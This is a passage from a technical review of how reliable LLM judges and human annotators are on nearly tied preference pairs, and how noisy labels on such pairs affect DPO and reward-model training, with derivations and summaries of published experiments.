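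Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm when ranking texts, because errors average out over many comparisons. Gemma-3-4B repeated its choice on only 9% of the closest pairs of school texts, yet its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the human ranking, almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69. Across all judges and both datasets, a judge's consistency on far pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well its ranking matched people's, compared with 0.25 for its consistency on close pairs.

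This argument is less reassuring for DPO, which trains on individual verdicts rather than a ranking. All but one of the 6,765 HelpSteer2 training prompts that Khorasani and colleagues used have a single pair of responses, so no other comparison for the same prompt can offset an error.

A judge can also be consistent but inaccurate. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes on six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with humans 70% of the time when the two models being compared had similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time when their win rates were far apart.

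The gap here is between two models rather than two answers, and evenly matched models sometimes give answers of very different quality. The people in the study also agreed with each other on only 81% of non-tied votes, so some of the 30% disagreement on closely matched models is probably due to human inconsistency.

A much larger study of position bias, *Judging the Judges* (2024) by Shi, Ma and colleagues, covered 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. It found that the quality gap strongly affected how often verdicts survived a swap, while length mattered little. However, the researchers calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts. For each model, they counted a consistent win over a baseline as 1 and a tie or an inconsistent verdict as a half, and measured how far the average was from 0.5. If $w$ is the share of consistent wins and $l$ the share of consistent losses, the gap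 is

$$\left|\,w + \frac{1-w-l}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\right| = \frac{|w-l|}{2}$$

The measured gap can never be more than half the share of consistent verdicts. If a judge is consistent on 60% of comparisons, the gap cannot exceed 0.3, however different the models are. Some of the relationship that Shi and colleagues found therefore follows from their definition of the gap, so Brocai and Becker's human gaps are better evidence.

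### When judges are unsure

Judges seem to change their verdicts mainly when they were unsure to begin with. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. They changed prompts in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the answers or adding a claim that most people preferred one of them. In all but two of the tests, verdicts flipped in 30% of cases where the verdict's original probability was below 0.6, but only 3% where it was above 0.9.

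Confidence did not prevent errors in the other two tests, which involved rewriting an answer in an emotional tone and adding a fake citation to the better answer. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. A judge can therefore be confident in a verdict that is wrong because of style, and a filter that removes only uncertain verdicts would keep such errors.

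Overall accuracy is weaker evidence about close calls. The 2026 LLM judges agreed with the labels in the DPO datasets on 72% to 80% of pairs. On questions with definite answers, where GPT-4-Turbo had written one response to be clearer and more coherent, they identified the better response 94% to 98% of the time. Near ties may explain much of this difference, and Lukassen and colleagues note that some rejected responses in the DPO data may be as good as the chosen ones. But mislabeled pairs with large gaps and differences in taste would also lower agreement, so we can't tell from these figures alone how many of the errors are on close pairs.

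### What swapping catches and misses

Zheng and colleagues suggested asking the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and declaring a winner only if the same answer wins both times. They count any other result as a tie, and a developer building a DPO dataset can discard tied pairs.

Suppose a judge perceives a difference $g$ between answers A and B, and also gives a bonus $b$ to whichever comes first. The judge's preference for A over B is $g + b$ when A comes first and $g - b$ when B does. Without random error, reversing the order changes the verdict exactly when $|g| < b$. Discarding inconsistent verdicts is therefore a form of gap-threshold filtering, with the judge's position bias $b$ as the threshold.

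A strongly biased judge therefore rejects many near ties. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-bench question twice to get pairs of very similar answers. With the standard prompt, Claude-v1 gave a consistent verdict on 23.8% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and GPT-4 on 65.0%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer.

But a judge with almost no position bias, like the best 2026 judges, can pick the same answer in both orders even when the difference it detects is tiny. Better judges may let more near ties through this filter, and their consistent verdicts may still be due to something irrelevant, such as length.

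The direction of position bias can also change with the task. When GPT-5.4-mini gave inconsistent verdicts, it favoured the first text 97% of the time for Brocai and Becker's school texts, but only 3% of the time for their essays. A developer who shows the judge each pair once therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming the judge always favours the first answer.

Swapping also catches some random errors. A judge that chooses at random between two equal answers will pick the same answer both times in half of cases, so half of these pairs stay in the dataset with an arbitrary label. The filter works better for pairs with a real difference. With the normally distributed errors described earlier, the chance of a wrong verdict is 24% at a true gap of 1. If the errors in the two verdicts were independent, discarding inconsistent pairs would reduce the share of wrong labels to 9%.

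The errors in a judge's two verdicts on the same pair are unlikely to be independent. Yang and colleagues asked judges to evaluate the same LLMBar pairs repeatedly, and the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. If the two verdicts had an error correlation of 0.7, discarding pairs where they disagree would reduce wrong labels only from 24% to 21%. Extra votes from the same judge also helped very little. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five.

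Swapping the order of two answers doesn't correct a judge's bias toward a feature of the answers themselves, such as length. To test for a preference for length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. Newer judges can have the opposite bias. All five of the 2026 LLM judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalized padding, even when it was in the better answer.

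Lukassen and colleagues also averaged each typed decision model's probabilities over both orders. This removes position bias completely, but accuracy changed by only −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points, so most of the errors must have had other causes.

These other errors can be large even when one answer is plainly better. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), Stephan, Zhu and colleagues had language models judge pairs of answers to mathematics problems, and averaged each judge's accuracy over both orders of the two answers. On problems that only one of the two answering models had solved correctly, accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model was right, but was often below 20% when the weaker model was right.

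Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly even when they are wrong. They could predict 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts from simple features of the writing. The judges were open models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and current models are better at mathematics, but the results still show that a scorer's errors are not always small. If a judge scores a wrong but well-written answer much higher than a correct one, the pair has a wide score gap and a flipped label, and neither swapping the answers nor filtering by gap will remove the pair.

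Judges that rate one answer at a time have no answer order to swap, and they often give close answers the same rating. Malik and colleagues noticed this when they asked language models to rate answers from 1 to 10. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses 29 pairs of deliberately comparable answers. Two judges rated one set of answers 9.3 on average and the other 9.4.

Rating answers individually and comparing them in pairs rarely produce opposite winners. They mostly differ on whether there is a winner. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 do both, and the results agreed 97% of the time when both methods gave a winner. Agreement fell to 70% when they included ties and counted inconsistent comparisons as ties.

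### People

People are more likely to declare a tie when two models are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs, but 21.1% for those in which neither model had much of a lead. As in the comparison of GPT-4 with human votes, closeness here describes the models rather than the individual answers. The results suggest that people recognize many close calls when they can vote for a tie. They don't show how often people choose the worse answer when they pick a winner.

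The labellers in Zheng and colleagues' study, mostly graduate students, also disagreed about what counts as a tie. Two labellers agreed 81% of the time when both named a winner, but only 63% of the time when ties were included. Part of this drop is expected, because agreement by chance falls from 50% with two options to 33% with three. Some choices seem to have been weakly held, since labellers who disagreed with GPT-4 were willing to change their minds in 34% of cases after seeing its judgment.

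Khorasani and colleagues tested whether weak preferences are less reliable. They used HelpSteer3, where annotators say which response they prefer and rate the strength of that preference from 1 to 3. They set aside one annotator's vote and kept the case only if at least two other annotators had voted and all of them preferred the same response. They then checked whether the vote they had set aside agreed.

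When the other annotators had only a weak preference (an average strength of 1.5 or less), the remaining annotator agreed with them in 96.35% of 3,236 cases. When their preference was stronger, the remaining annotator agreed in all 3,929 cases. This fits the idea that errors concentrate on close calls, but even weak preferences were very reliable by this measure.

The data may make people look more consistent than they are. The published counts match 2,467 pairs with three votes each. The votes split two to one on only 118 of those pairs, or about 5%, which is far less disagreement than Zhang and colleagues found in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref.

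Perfect agreement in 3,929 cases is also surprising if people judged independently. The way the developers cleaned the dataset could explain it. If they removed pairs with widely differing votes, disagreements could remain only where the majority had a weak preference. The audit would then overstate how closely the strength of a preference tracks its reliability.

Those rates leave out pairs with only ties or slight preferences, so disagreement isn't limited to weak preferences. But they don't show how agreement changes with preference strength in HelpSteer2 or MultiPref. We can reasonably expect more disagreement where people report only slight preferences, but this is an inference for these two datasets.

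The question is hard to settle with more human data because human evaluation is expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a consistency test for LLM judges with 650 questions, each with six answers that form 15 pairs. Twenty graduate students evaluated a small sample, with different students seeing the two orders of each pair so that nobody could repeat a remembered verdict. The researchers estimated that running the full test with human experts would take 100 days and cost about $82,000.

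## What a near tie does to the DPO update

Scorers tend to be least reliable on close pairs, so the preference label on a near tie is often little better than random. The damage to training depends on how strongly DPO responds to that label.

### The push from a single pair

Write $m$ for the implicit gap of one pair, so that its loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. A training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is

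$$\nabla_\theta \log \sigma(m) = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,g, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

The vector $g$ is the change in the weights that most quickly makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ scales this change. It is $\beta/2$ when the gap $m$ is zero, approaches $\beta$ as training shifts the model towards the rejected response, and falls towards zero as training shifts it towards the chosen one.

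Neither the DPO loss nor this formula includes the score gap, so a near tie starts with the same factor of $\beta/2$ as a clear pair. The size of the update also depends on $g$, which can be small when the two texts are almost the same, but $g$ depends on their wording, not their scores.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) write in *PLC-DPO* that when a pair is flipped or has no real winner, DPO "turns that error into a direct gradient on the policy." Their method tries to recognize such pairs by their implicit gaps, but it has to begin with ordinary DPO because early in training the gaps are too weak to show which labels are doubtful. In the reliability model of Luo and colleagues, each pair has a weight between 0 and 1. A true tie has a weight of one half, at which its gradient is exactly zero. Ordinary DPO in effect gives every pair a weight of 1.

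### Signal and noise

To see what unreliable labels do on average, let $m$ now be the implicit gap in favour of the truly better response, whichever one the label marks as chosen. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is right and pushes towards the better response with strength $\sigma(-m)$, in units of $\beta$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is wrong and pushes the other way with strength $\sigma(m)$. Since $\sigma(m) + \sigma(-m) = 1$, the average push is

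$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$$

The two possible pushes, $\sigma(-m)$ and $-\sigma(m)$, are always exactly 1 apart, so the variance is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ whatever the gap.

At the start of training the average push is $0.5 - \varepsilon$. A clear pair with a flip probability of 5% has an average push of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so its signal is about twice its noise. For a near tie with a flip probability of 45%, the average push is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so the noise is ten times the signal. (For the scorer in the earlier example, with $s = 1$ and $\tau = 2$, these are pairs with observed gaps of about 2.8 and 0.2.)

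Summing the pushes of $n$ independent pairs multiplies the signal by $n$ and the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. The number of pairs needed for a given signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/(0.5-\varepsilon)^2$. This is 0.235 for the clear pair and 99 for the near tie, so about 420 near ties give the same signal-to-noise ratio as one clear pair.

| Flip probability | Average push at $m=0$ | Pairs needed to match one at 5% | Gap at which the average push is zero | Lowest average loss |
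|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 1 | 2.94 | 0.199 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 7.6 | 1.39 | 0.500 |
| 35% | 0.15 | 43 | 0.62 | 0.647 |
| 45% | 0.05 | 422 | 0.20 | 0.688 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough | 0 | 0.693 |

Near ties add noise to the update. Suppose a batch has 64 pairs, half with a 5% chance of a flipped label and half with a 45% chance, and all of them affect the weights along the same direction. The near ties supply 10% of the average push and 84% of the variance from labels. The signal-to-noise ratio is 5.2 for the whole batch, compared with 11.7 for the 32 clear pairs alone. If both flip probabilities were known, the weighting that maximizes this ratio would give each near tie about one forty-seventh of the weight of a clear pair, and even then the near ties would raise the ratio only about 0.1% above that of the clear pairs alone.

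This calculation leaves out the noise from differences between prompts, which is present even when every label is correct. Near ties therefore contribute a smaller share of the total noise in a real batch than calculated here.

### One label per pair

The average push reaches zero when $\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon$, or

$$m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This is the ideal implicit gap from earlier, with $1-\varepsilon$ as the probability that people prefer the better response. When the flip probability is 45%, the gap is 0.20, so a model trained on many independent labels for each near tie would learn a slight preference and then stop widening the gap.

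A model trained on only one label for a pair has no such stopping point. The loss $-\log \sigma(m)$, with $m$ now measured in the label's direction, keeps falling as $m$ grows, and the push $\sigma(-m)$ stays above zero at every finite gap. If the model is flexible enough to adjust the odds for one pair without changing its behaviour on others, training therefore keeps widening the gap in the label's direction. With $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit gap of 0.20 means that training has multiplied the odds of the labelled winner over the other response by $e^2$, or about 7. A gap of 3 means a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. For a near tie with a flip probability of 45%, there is a 45% chance that this shift favours the worse response.

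Two papers address this growth. Luo and colleagues found that implicit gaps grow as a policy sharpens, so a fixed cutoff for judging labels would flag more and more pairs. To prevent this, they first divide each gap by a measure of the typical spread. Deng and colleagues point out that if the model can get every label right, scaling up its parameters keeps reducing the loss, and they call regularization or early stopping indispensable.

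A real DPO run goes further along this path the longer it trains. In a single pass over the data, the model trains on each label once and has little chance to memorize it, but several passes make memorization more likely.

### How near ties gain influence during training

The chosen responses in clear pairs are usually better for similar reasons. If most chosen responses are correct and most rejected ones contain errors, learning from some of these pairs also raises the implicit gap on the rest, so the updates from all of them shrink. Near ties have no such consistent difference in quality, so their implicit gaps stay close to zero for longer and their factor stays close to $\beta/2$.

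Suppose training has brought the clear pairs in the batch above to a gap of 2.5 and the near ties to a gap of 0.1. The average push of a clear pair has dropped from 0.45 to 0.026, and that of a near tie from 0.05 to 0.025, so the near ties now supply half the signal. The variance hasn't changed, because it doesn't depend on $m$, and the batch's signal-to-noise ratio has fallen from 5.2 to 0.5. Late updates therefore consist mostly of label noise because the clear pairs provide less signal, not because the near ties have become more harmful.

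Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, make a related argument. They say that when the reference policy agrees poorly with human preferences, ambiguous pairs can dominate the gradient and make the trained model generalize worse. Their remedy is RAPPO (Reliable Alignment for Preference Policy Optimization), which removes some pairs from every batch. It first sets aside the pairs for which

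$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold, usually 1 (and unrelated to the spread of true gaps, for which $\tau$ stood earlier). At a threshold of 1, these are the pairs for which the reference policy gives the chosen response no higher a probability than the rejected one. RAPPO ranks them by their current loss, discards the $q$ pairs with the highest loss, and trains on everything else. Zhu and colleagues state theorems that no other choice of pairs gives a larger expected decrease in the loss from one step, or a smaller variance in that decrease.

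In Zhu and colleagues' test on controlling sentiment and toxicity, removing four pairs from each batch of 32 raised the reward score from 1.55 with DPO to 1.68 and cut the share of toxic output from 6.3% to 2.3%. Removing eight pairs gave a lower reward of 1.64, so removing too many pairs discards useful data. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, they report a helpfulness score 34.8% above DPO's.

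RAPPO does not use score gaps, so these results are only indirect evidence about near ties. A pair has a high loss when training has moved the model against its label. At $m = -2$ the factor is $0.88\beta$, about nineteen times the factor at $m = 3$, so such pairs have an outsized influence. But a near tie still at $m = 0$ has a loss of 0.693, and the filter will usually remove pairs with a higher loss first. It is most likely to remove clear pairs with flipped labels, because everything else the model has learned contradicts those labels. Response length also affects the selection, because the probability of a whole response falls with its length. The first step will therefore tend to set aside pairs in which the chosen response is longer.

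### Parameter shrinkage

Deng and colleagues argue instead that errors in the scores make the model's learned preferences too weak. They assume the true reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), \omega^* \rangle$, where $\phi$ is a list of features of the response and $\omega^*$ holds their correct weights. For one pair, let $\Delta\phi$ be the better response's features minus the worse one's, and let $u = \langle \Delta\phi, \omega^* \rangle > 0$ be the true difference in reward. The labels come from a scorer that adds an outside error $\zeta$ to this difference, so a label is correct with probability $\sigma(u + \zeta)$.

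With no error, the weights that minimize the loss are $\omega^*$, and the model predicts $\sigma(u)$ for each pair. With error, the labels favour the better response with an average probability of $\mathbb{E}_\zeta[\sigma(u+\zeta)]$. The logistic function bends downward for positive inputs, so an error that lowers the difference costs more probability than an equal error in the other direction adds. By Jensen's inequality,

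$$\mathbb{E}_\zeta[\sigma(u+\zeta)] < \sigma(u)$$

A model with weights $\omega^*$ would therefore predict stronger preferences than the labels show, and shrinking its weights towards zero can lower its loss. For example, if the true difference is 1 and the error is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, the average probability is $(\sigma(2) + \sigma(0))/2 = 0.69$ instead of 0.73, and the difference that best fits it is 0.80 instead of 1. If the error is very large, the labels are nearly random and weights of zero fit them well.

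The argument assumes that the error averages zero and is small compared with the true difference, so that $u + \zeta$ stays in the region where the logistic function bends downward. The second condition fails in a near tie. The result still holds if positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely, because for any $u > 0$ and any $z \neq 0$, the average of $\sigma(u+z)$ and $\sigma(u-z)$ is less than $\sigma(u)$. The derivation doesn't cover a bias towards length or confident wording, because such a bias isn't symmetric.

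Shrinkage also depends on the model fitting average preference probabilities. If the model instead memorizes one noisy label per pair, its gaps end up too wide rather than too narrow. Reward models show shrinkage on data they haven't trained on. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. As the share of flipped labels rose, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Accuracy fell much less, and with 30% of labels flipped the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The low end of that range is weak, since a model whose best accuracy is 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing. Some of the lost confidence was unwarranted. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels cut the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual results from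 0.183 to 0.086.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found the same pattern in reward models trained on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between chosen and rejected responses for an 86-million-parameter model, and halving it for a 2-billion-parameter model took 33%. Swapping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points.

If every weight shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of responses stays the same and the policy moves less far from the reference. Dividing $\beta$ by that factor would restore the lost distance. Shrinkage can therefore explain why a model has learned too little, but not why Chen and colleagues' models trained on data with tied pairs did worse than models trained without them at the same distance from the reference policy.

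Deng and colleagues recommend training on pairs with large gaps, partly because the labels on these pairs are less likely to be wrong. They add that large observed gaps, such as those between the best and worst of several samples, tend to overstate the true gaps, and that this inflates the learned weights and offsets the shrinkage. The two errors may not be equal in size.

### Why small mistakes can do harm

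Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal responses does little harm in itself. If the true gap is 0.1, a model that learns the flipped label gives an answer that is 0.1 worse. With normal errors and $s = 1$, the expected loss, which is the flip probability times the gap, is 0.05 at a true gap of 0.1, 0.24 at a gap of 1, and 0.05 again at a gap of 3. By this measure, near ties do as little harm as clear wins, and pairs in between do the most.

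The harm must therefore come from what the update does to other prompts. For a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, training on pair $i$ changes the implicit gap of another pair $j$ by about

$$\eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m_i)\;g_i \cdot g_j$$

The dot product $g_i \cdot g_j$ measures how much the contrast between the two responses in pair $i$ resembles the contrast in pair $j$. When two responses are almost equal in quality, they differ mostly in other features, such as length, format, tone or choice of detail. Training on that pair therefore mostly teaches the model a preference about those features.

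If the labels are random, these updates nearly cancel out for a common feature, but often not for a rare one. Suppose only ten near ties in the dataset differ in some particular respect, such as whether the response opens with a definition. Ten coin tosses split seven to three or more unevenly 34% of the time, so the model often gets a net push towards an arbitrary habit. A language model can pick up a very large number of such features, each from only a few pairs, so it can end up with many preferences that nobody intended.

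Biased labels don't cancel out, even for common features. In the earlier example of a length-biased judge, the longer response won 76% of near ties. At the start of training, that gives an average push of 0.26 towards length, against 0.02 towards quality. This effect also appeared in Viswanathan and colleagues' models, which were trained with reinforcement learning instead of DPO and learned to hedge from labels on equally correct answers.

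Gao and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on DPO policies. They measured how often the trained model's answer beat the starting model's. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50%, which makes every pair equivalent to a tie, the trained model lost more often than it won. Random labels don't push the model in any direction on average at the start, so this drop must come from noise or memorization. The harm also grew faster at high error rates. Adding 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

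They also found that uniform flips did about as much damage as normal and logistic errors. If the damage depended on the direct harm from each mistake, uniform flips should have been worse, because more of them fall on clear pairs. The use of win rate to measure success may explain part of this, because it counts a narrow loss the same as a wide one. Stronger regularization did not help. Raising $\beta$ sometimes added to the damage, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made the models considerably worse.

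The overall error rate seems to be a poorer guide when errors come from a real judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models with online DPO, where a judge labels fresh pairs of responses from the current policy. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set, at every size, than judges that answered directly, yet the direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues note that it matters where a judge errs as well as how often, since different pairs push the weights in different directions. However, they did not measure gradients, and the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The model that rated the final stories also answered directly, so it may have shared some of the direct judges' preferences.

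### Experiments that corrupt selected labels

Wu ran a cleaner test on reward models, comparing two conditions that flipped the same number of labels. One flipped the labels of the 30% of training pairs with the smallest gaps, and the other flipped those of the 30% with the largest.

Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models tested, while reversing the clear pairs left it largely intact. After training on reversed close pairs, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, compared with 23% after training on reversed clear pairs. Randomly swapping 30% of all labels changed the ranking of 20% of test pairs, and swapping half changed 44%.

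Wu concludes that corrupted labels on ambiguous pairs are far more damaging than the same number on clear pairs. That fits the argument that close pairs keep a large share of the gradient after the model has learned the clear ones, since reward models and DPO use the same logistic loss. But reversing every label in a group is very different from the noise on near ties. A near tie with a 45% flip probability has an average push of $+0.05$ at the start. Reversing all such labels makes the flip probability 55% and the average push $-0.05$, which is a very small change. For the reversal to do so much damage, the original labels on those pairs must have contained much correct information. Wu's result is therefore evidence that close pairs strongly influence training, and that many pairs with small margins in this dataset did not have the unreliable labels expected of near ties. No condition randomized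 the labels of the close pairs, which would have been a more relevant test.

Another of Wu's measurements supports the idea that the model ranks responses by irrelevant features when labels contain no information. The correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of labels randomly swapped. With half swapped, the rewards shrank close to zero, but their rank order still had a correlation of 0.39 with length. Labels swapped at that rate are equally likely to favour either response, so they can't have taught the model to prefer long ones. The preference probably comes from how the pretrained network represents text, and it shows once there is nothing else to rank responses by.

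In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) took clear comparisons and made them ambiguous instead of reversing them. Their setting is artificial, with two possible responses, 10 numbers to describe each prompt, and a known true reward. They randomly chose between 10% and 80% of about 16,000 comparisons and redrew the preference probability of each chosen one from between 0.4 and 0.6. They then trained a small neural network on the full set and measured its regret on clean test data. Regret, the true reward of the better response minus that of the response the network picked, rose as the ambiguous share grew.

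The redrawn probabilities average 0.5, so they weaken the preference in the data without reversing it. When 80% of labels are ambiguous, a response that people would prefer 95% of the time still wins 59% of comparisons. A network with unlimited data would still learn the right ranking, so the added regret comes from the variance of a limited number of labels, without any bias. The experiment doesn't show how much of that regret is due to harmful noise and how much to the loss of useful comparisons, because it didn't include a network trained only on the comparisons that stayed clear.

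The paper's theory also puts a limit on regret. If $E$ is the squared error of the learned reward, then regret is at most a constant times

$$E^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is larger when fewer prompts have a close contest between the best response and an alternative. With $E = 0.01$ and ignoring the constant, the limit is 0.22 with no restriction on close contests and 0.10 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Regret already counts a mistake between near equals as a small one, so a problem full of close contests looks harder even by a measure that forgives them. But $\alpha$ describes the prompts the model will face, and a developer can't change those by removing near ties from the training data.

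Wu did not train a DPO policy on the altered labels, and neither did Luo, Ge and their colleagues. Wu's only test of practical effects used a reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses, and it covered random swaps, not selective ones. With half the labels swapped, picking by reward was no better than picking at random. A reward model learns only a score for each response, whereas DPO training changes the probability of every word the policy might write, so the relative harm of close and clear pairs could differ between the two.

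### What "instability" means here

Papers often say that ambiguous pairs make DPO unstable, but they mean different things by "unstable". The signal-to-noise calculation predicts noisy gradients, but none of these experiments measured gradient noise separately for pairs with small and large score gaps. The closest evidence comes from Luo, Ge and colleagues' simulations, where results varied more between repeated runs as the share of ambiguous labels increased.

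In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) call training unstable when the loss curve is uneven. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dialogue data and found that the loss was steadier and the final model better when each batch contained pairs with widely varying margins. Their margin is the model's log probability of the chosen response minus its log probability of the rejected one, which differs from both the score gap and the implicit gap. When the pairs within each batch are similar, the loss can also jump up and down simply because some batches are harder than others, so the uneven curve doesn't show that small score gaps cause unstable training.

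The loss on near ties should stay almost flat during training, even when the model learns the correct preference. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693. For pairs with a flip probability of 45%, a model that has learned the correct preference still has an average loss of 0.688, whereas for a flip probability of 5%, the loss can fall to 0.199. If the training loss on the 45% pairs drops well below 0.688, the model has most likely memorized their labels.

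*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) examines a different problem. It finds that DPO depends heavily on the model it starts from and can shift probability to irrelevant or unwanted responses. Both this shift and likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen response itself falls, can happen even when the labels are correct.

In the strictest sense, instability means divergence, where the loss or the weights grow without limit and the run fails. The formula gives little reason to expect this from near ties in particular, because the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ never exceeds $\beta$ and is the same for all pairs at the start. Even when all the labels were random, Gao and colleagues report that the model ended up worse than it started, but they do not report divergence.

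## When the two responses are also nearly the same text

Training on a correctly labeled pair can still lower the probability of the chosen response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The loss falls during training, but so does the average log probability of the chosen responses. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, and that lead can grow while the log probabilities of both fall, as long as the rejected one's falls further. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be as good as the chosen one or much worse. Pairs of similar responses seem especially prone to likelihood displacement.

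### How lowering one response lowers the other

Let $a$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log probability and $b$ the gradient of the rejected one's. DPO moves the weights along $a - b$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what a small step does to each response:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|a\|^2 - a \cdot b\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(a \cdot b - \|b\|^2\big)$$

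Here $C$ is the learning rate times the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ from the single-pair gradient. The inner product $a \cdot b$ is large when a weight change that makes one response more likely also makes the other more likely. It appears in both formulas, so the probabilities of the two responses don't change independently, an effect Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The chosen response becomes less likely when $a \cdot b$ exceeds $\|a\|^2$.

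The table applies the formulas to some invented gradients, with changes in units of $C$.

| Length of $a$ | Length of $b$ | Cosine between them | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | +0.40 | −0.84 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.08 | −0.36 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.36 | +0.08 |

If the two responses' gradients have the same length, their overlap slows learning but doesn't reverse it. The chosen response's probability falls only if the gradients overlap and the rejected response's gradient is longer.

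The last two rows are the same pair with its labels swapped. If labels were random, the probabilities of the two responses would fall together about as often as they rose together, and these movements would cancel on average at the first step. But Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient. A likely reason is that a word's gradient grows as its probability falls, so each step that lowers the rejected response's probability also tends to lengthen its gradient.

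### One changed word

Yuan and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 small, an early language model, on tweets with a known sentiment. For a positive tweet, the chosen response might be "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." and the rejected one "Negative sentiment based on my judgement."

DPO raises the probability of "Positive" as the first word and lowers that of "Negative". The two words compete for the same position, so both changes make "Positive" more likely. The remaining words are the same in both responses. DPO raises their probability after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative", and these opposing pushes act on mostly the same weights. Yuan and colleagues assume that the shared words are more probable in the chosen response. Under this assumption, the shared words have larger gradients in the rejected response, so the downward push outweighs the upward one.

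Suppose that a shared word has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.8 in the rejected one, with only one alternative word in each case, and that both contexts use the same adjustable word scores. One step then lowers the word's log probability in the chosen response by 0.02, in units of $C$. If "Positive" and "Negative" were equally likely before the step, the log probability of "Positive" rises by 1 in the same units. About 50 such shared words would cancel this gain, so a long shared ending matters more than a short one.

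In the experiment, the chosen response became more likely when both responses were single words, less likely when they shared a short ending, and less likely still when the shared ending was longer. This supports the idea that more shared text means more displacement. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical words were almost parallel. However, the measured gradients did not satisfy the formula's condition for a fall in the chosen response's probability, even in the two cases where it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the one-step approximation is too loose.

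Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had already linked displacement to similar wording in *Smaug* (2024). By Yuan and colleagues' account, they saw chosen responses become less likely on datasets where the two responses had a small edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, replaces the implicit gap $d_\theta$ in the loss with

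$$d_\theta + \lambda \min(0,\, r_w)$$

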